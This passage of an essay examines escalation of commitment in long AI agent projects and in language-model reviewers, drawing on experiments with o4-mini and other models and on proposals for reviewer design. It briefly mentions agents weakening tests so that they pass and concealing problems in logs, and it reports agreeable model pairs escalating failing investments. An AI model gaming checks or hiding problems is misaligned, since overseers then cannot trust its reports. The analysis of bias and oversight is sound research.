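| Personality | No advantage over the existing method | Choice of main claim, before a fair comparison | The agent's own comparison overturned the claim |
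| Tables | Conclusion that no internal signal could work | After six approaches had failed in the first 14 hours | Self-review said six failures did not prove this |
| Tables | Recommended detector was not new | After the agent gave up on internal signals | Self-review described it as off-the-shelf |

A reviewer looking at the tables project just after the sixth approach failed could have asked whether six quick failures justified giving up. The agent still had more than 100 hours before its original deadline, enough to repeat a 14-hour search seven times.

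A reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The two project agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to one lenient outside tool. Neither restarted its project, though they could have set fresh agents to work on a new approach. Like the quality-assurance contractors in California, the reviewing agent could warn but couldn't stop the work.

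The agents' persistence after repeated bad news looks like escalation of commitment, but they had also abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours on weak evidence, and they finished with over half of their model budgets unspent. Kirgis and colleagues had required a paper and offered no way to abstain, which may explain why the agents kept revising. When the researchers repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up its $3,000 in just over two days but had many of the same weaknesses, so unspent money can't fully explain them. The coauthors disagree about whether the underlying problem was poor creativity, poor judgment or getting locked into an early idea.

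The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents' self-reviews raised many of the same objections, which makes it less likely that the human reviewers' verdicts came only from prejudice. But the self-reviews never recommended accepting any draft, so they might have rejected good papers too.

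### How the conditions of review differed

| | Bun | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's stake | Sumner launched and supervised the work, and the model's developer employed him | The reviewers had supplied the questions but took no part in the agents' work |
| Objective tests | A large existing test suite | A nine-page limit, which both papers broke; otherwise expert judgment |
| Cost of a full second attempt | About $165,000 and 11 days, plus further review | Up to $3,000, computing credits and six days, plus further review |
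| Salvage | The guide, the workflows and most of the code | Literature reviews, experiment code and a few minor findings |
| Consequence of refusal | Bun would stay in Zig, with its memory bugs | The original papers were unaffected, and nobody was waiting to use the agents' versions |

Sumner had more reason than the academic reviewers to want the work to succeed, and he accepted the port while they turned down the papers. Escalation of commitment would predict this, but so would a difference in quality, since the port had passed a demanding set of tests and the papers had failed even the agents' own reviews. The projects differ in every row of the table, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

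The two cases are also self-selected. Sumner might not have published such a detailed account of a failed port, and Kirgis and colleagues chose questions they considered representative of top research. Two such cases cannot be used to measure a bias. Neither source reports that a reviewer approved work to avoid losing progress. Sumner says he approved the port because of the test results and the code's close match to the original, and the academic reviewers did not approve any work.

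Porting Bun again would take longer than producing and merging the new code, because the team would also have to check it. On the day of the merge, Willison (2026) quoted the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto as saying that Bun could probably switch to any language in "roughly a week or two". That is about right for producing and merging the code, but the stable release came 14 weeks after the merge. Although new features may have caused much of that delay, the team also had to find regressions and run 11 rounds of security review.

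The two projects also differed in how much of the work a single objection put at risk. When one of Bun's tests failed, agents could usually repair a small piece of code and keep everything else, so Sumner could reject faulty work many times without rejecting the whole project. If the port had passed every test but been much too slow because of its basic design, he could have fixed it only by discarding much of what the agents had built. In the personality paper, an objection to the hand-picked traits affected most of the experiments that followed.

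## Language models as reviewers of a failing project

In both of those projects, language models reviewed other agents' work before any person accepted or rejected it. A model seems well suited to the job because it has no career or colleagues to worry about and, if it starts fresh, no earlier decision to defend. But models may have learned the habit of persisting with failing projects from human writing.

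### Staw's task with a model as the executive

The most detailed test is *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, in which Barkett, Long and Kröger ran 6,500 trials with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In the first 2,000 trials, the model played the executive in Staw's story and divided $20 million between the two divisions. Either the model or a predecessor had made the first investment. When the model had made it, the researchers stressed its responsibility by telling it that its job depended on sound judgment.

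| Who chose the division | Given to that division after bad results | Given to that division after good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

Students in Staw's study who had made the first funding choice themselves gave their failing division about $13 million. The model gave about a third as much. It gave slightly less when it had made the first choice itself than when it hadn't, which is the opposite of what self-justification predicts.

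The same figures allow a rough check on whether the earlier $10 million mattered, and they show no sign of a sunk-cost effect. In Staw's story, one division recovers while the other declines, so when the chosen division did well, the rest of the $20 million went to a declining division that had not received the first investment. That division got $5.59 million when the model was responsible and $5.81 million when it wasn't. A declining division therefore got slightly less if the company had already invested in it.

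This result doesn't show that the model reasoned well. Always giving a quarter of the money to the declining division would produce almost the same table. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that the figures in the original experiment don't show which division would earn more from new investment. The prompts also kept Staw's division names and his dates of 1967 and 1972, so the model may have recognised a famous experiment from its training data, which a reviewer of agent work usually won't be able to do.

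### An adviser that rejected nearly everything

In another 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment alone. The vice president now proposed either reinvesting in the same division or moving the money to the other one. The third column of the table is based on the assumption that the better-performing division is the better investment.

| Results so far | Proposed plan | Sensible? | Plans the model supported |
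|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Reinvest | No | 0% |
| Bad | Shift | Yes | 12.6% |
| Good | Reinvest | Yes | 5.6% |
| Good | Shift | No | 85.8% |

The model supported none of the 500 plans to reinvest after bad results, but it also turned down 87.4% of the plans to leave the failing division. Its rejection is therefore weak evidence that a plan is unwise. If half of all plans after bad results are unwise, a rejection raises the chance that a plan is unwise only from 50% to 53%.

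A late reviewer like this would be expensive. The earlier figures were $200,000 for a flaw that passes and $20,000 for rework. If 5 of 100 pieces of work have a serious flaw, rejecting all five avoids $1 million in losses. But the reviewer would also send back about 83 of the 95 sound pieces, and reworking all 88 would cost $1.76 million.

The answers after good results are even stranger, because the model opposed staying with a successful division and supported leaving it. The percentages may not mean what they seem to, since Barkett and colleagues describe them in some places as support for the vice president's plan and in others as support for escalation. If they are the share of answers that favoured the original division, three of the four rows make sense, but the 5.6% doesn't. Neither reading makes sense of all four rows, so the 0% is weak evidence that a model would make a good reviewer.

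### Two models deciding together

Barkett and colleagues also ran 500 trials in which two models exchanged three rounds of messages before the final decision. In every trial, the first investment had gone badly and the models were responsible for it. The models escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%) when one decided alone with the other as its adviser, and in 249 of 251 (99.2%) when they decided jointly as peers.

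Some of the reported numbers can't be right. The paper gives the average share of the money going to Consumer Products as 0.462 for the sole deciders, 0.992 for the peers and 0.487 overall, but with two groups of almost equal size, the overall average would be about 0.73. The first two figures are identical to the escalation rates, so somebody probably copied them into the wrong column. The paper also states that each group would have had about 68 escalations if its structure made no difference. The correct number is about 182, and 68 is the expected number of runs without escalation.

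The main comparison still holds despite these mistakes. The paper's test statistic of 174.77 follows from the counts of 115 and 249 with a standard correction. Even the 0.487 may be correct, because Consumer Products wasn't necessarily the division the models had chosen first.

A harder problem is that the paper's methods section gives no cut-off for escalation. When the model decided alone after its own choice had gone badly, it never gave the failing division more than $8 million of the $20 million. If escalation means giving that division more than half, the rate was 0% for a model alone, 46% with an adviser and 99% with a peer. Increases that large could mean that discussion is very harmful, or that the instructions to the pairs differed in some other way. The paper interprets this experiment inconsistently, listing it among those in which the model behaved rationally and then calling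 its result perhaps the most concerning.

If the effect is real, the models may have been too agreeable, each accepting whatever the other proposed first. Continuing the existing plan may also be an easy proposal for two parties to agree on. Barkett and colleagues tested neither explanation.

### A character with a stake in the project

In the last 2,000 trials, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years and whose stock options depended on it. The executive was also going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay and might lose the job. On average, the model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

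The experiment had no control group that saw the same divisions without the life story. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split, but the model had given a failing division only 23% of the money when it played an ordinary responsible executive. The stock options also give the character a selfish *future* reason to support the division, so the experiment tests a conflict of interest at least as much as it tests escalation.

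The 2,000 trials are also weaker evidence than they seem, because one model answered the same prompt every time. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60%. Given the average, nearly all the answers must have been one of those two figures. Different wording might have produced a quite different result.

All four experiments used only o4-mini, which is now old.

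### Tests on other models

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases in management decisions. In the escalation test, the model read about a past decision and evidence that it had been a mistake, then rated how strongly it intended to change the decision. One version attributed the decision to the model and the other to somebody else. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a positive score meant that the model reported a weaker intention to change its own decision than somebody else's.

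GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation of commitment. It would get about that score if it rated its intention to change a decision at 70% when the decision was its own and 80% when it was somebody else's. It scored 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number sway an estimate. In another test, the models chose whether to sell an investment that had gained value or one that had lost it. People often hold on to the loser, but the models on average strongly preferred to sell it.

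Malberg and colleagues' escalation test concerns responsibility and involves no money already spent. Yet *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as having found that models recommend continuing failing projects when sunk costs are mentioned. Anyone who relies on that description will overestimate the evidence for a sunk-cost effect in models.

Huang and colleagues reused the 2024 tests on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but their main figures average escalation with 29 other biases. Instructing the models to think carefully and rely only on objective facts made them slightly less accurate on these decision problems, so telling a reviewer to ignore sunk costs might not help. On survey questions, the models picked the first option listed 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. A review form that always lists "approve" first could therefore bias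 the verdict toward approval, separately from any effect of the project's history.

Newer studies test for sunk-cost effects directly. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, whatever the subject of the story or the personality the model was playing. The effect in people is about 35 percentage points. The paper also cites a test of eight other models in which the effect was negligible. But the stories in its own experiment stated outright that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. A reviewer has to work that out, and in the valve experiment, biased beliefs about the prospects were the main cause of escalation.

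*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game in which players fill fishing nets by collecting three kinds of marine animals. People keep working on their current net long after another becomes the better choice. The researchers conclude from this game and their main task that models rarely match people in choosing goals unless developers run them with special techniques. Human results on persistence are therefore a poor guide to how a model would behave at a checkpoint.

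### Dead ends in an agent's history

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports the experiment most relevant to long agent projects. The researchers took agents that answer questions by searching documents, gave each one a ready-made history of searches and results that had led to a dead end, and measured how often it switched to another strategy. As a control, they also used histories filled with neutral documents, since any long history might make a model less flexible.

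Eight of the nine models switched less often after a dead end than this comparison would predict. The drop was largest for Qwen and between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points for the other seven. The ninth, MiniMax, showed almost no effect. A dead end should make an agent more willing to try something else, so switching less often is hard to defend as good judgment.

This may not be a sunk-cost effect, though. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text they are given, so several searches of one kind may make another of the same kind more likely. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another possible cause, in which an agent that picks whatever looks best at each step makes short-sighted commitments early on, and these grow and become difficult to undo. The right remedy depends on the cause, and hiding a project's budget would not fix either of these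 problems.

Some persistence is also justified. *Agent Sunk Costs*, a short personal note, points out that the computing already used is gone but the partial work still exists, so continuing can be rational if changing course would destroy that work. Its example would make a simple test. A user asks an agent for something and adds "or is that too complicated?", either in the original request or after the agent has started. The agent should give the same answer in both cases unless its work so far is worth keeping.

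Models can also judge long records of work by other agents. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) used a model to diagnose why agents had failed at long tasks, and checked its diagnoses against experts' labels on a pilot sample. But finding the cause of a known failure is easier than deciding whether unfinished work contains one. The study also didn't test whether the judge became more lenient as work accumulated.

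### When the reviewer shares context with the agents

No experiment described here put a model at a late checkpoint and varied only the work that had gone before. What follows is inference.

The agent that did the work might review it, or a new copy of the model might read the full transcript. A new copy has no memory of the project, which sounds like a clean start. But the search agents hadn't done the work in their histories either. The researchers had written it for them, and having it in the context was enough to change what they did. Giving a fresh reviewer the whole transcript may therefore undo much of the benefit of starting fresh. If a reviewer who saw only the work would reject 60% of seriously flawed pieces, and the transcript lowered this by the same 3.6 to 17.4 points, it would reject between 43% and 56%. (The 60% is invented, and switching a search strategy is not the same as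 rejecting work.)

A new copy of the model may also agree with the original choices because it is the same model. If the first copy favored a certain design, the second probably will too, with or without the transcript. This matters because agreement alone can make people persist with a decision they inherited. A model from another developer would be more independent, though models trained on similar text may share some preferences.

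The experiment with peers has problems, but it is still a reason not to let the reviewer and the author negotiate the verdict. If the author can answer each objection until both agree, the review becomes a joint decision. Bun's reviewing agents avoided this because they saw each change without its author's reasoning. Anthropic's evaluator did negotiate with the generator, but they negotiated what would count as done, before the generator had any work to defend. If the author needs to correct a factual mistake, the reviewer can record its verdict before the author responds.

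Instructions can give a reviewer a stake as well. The prompt "You are the lead engineer responsible for shipping this release" puts the reviewer in a mild version of the finance executive's situation. A safer prompt would describe the task and leave out what the reviewer stands to gain.

If the history is hidden, a reviewer who sees only stage nine can't easily estimate the cost of rework, and may miss a problem that runs through several stages or a test that an agent weakened to make it pass. An organisation can divide the review among copies of a model, which is hard to do with people because they can't forget what they have read. One copy can compare the work with the original specification, another can search the logs for concealed problems, and a third can estimate the cost of redoing the work. Somebody can then combine their answers using the rejection rule.

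Organisations can also measure this bias in their own reviewers fairly cheaply. They could submit the same flawed work with no history, with a long neutral history and with a long record of effort. Alternatively, they could change only the label, from "stage 9 of 30" to "stage 9 of 10". An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rejection rate from 60% to 50% would require about 390 reviews of each version. Those reviews should cover many different flawed pieces, because a model may give almost the same answer each time it reviews the same one.

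A model that can only warn, like the reviewing agent in the research-paper project, cannot stop a failing project itself, even if it is unbiased. When a person has the final say, their reluctance to discard the work again affects the decision. They also have good reason to overrule a reviewer that rejects almost everything.
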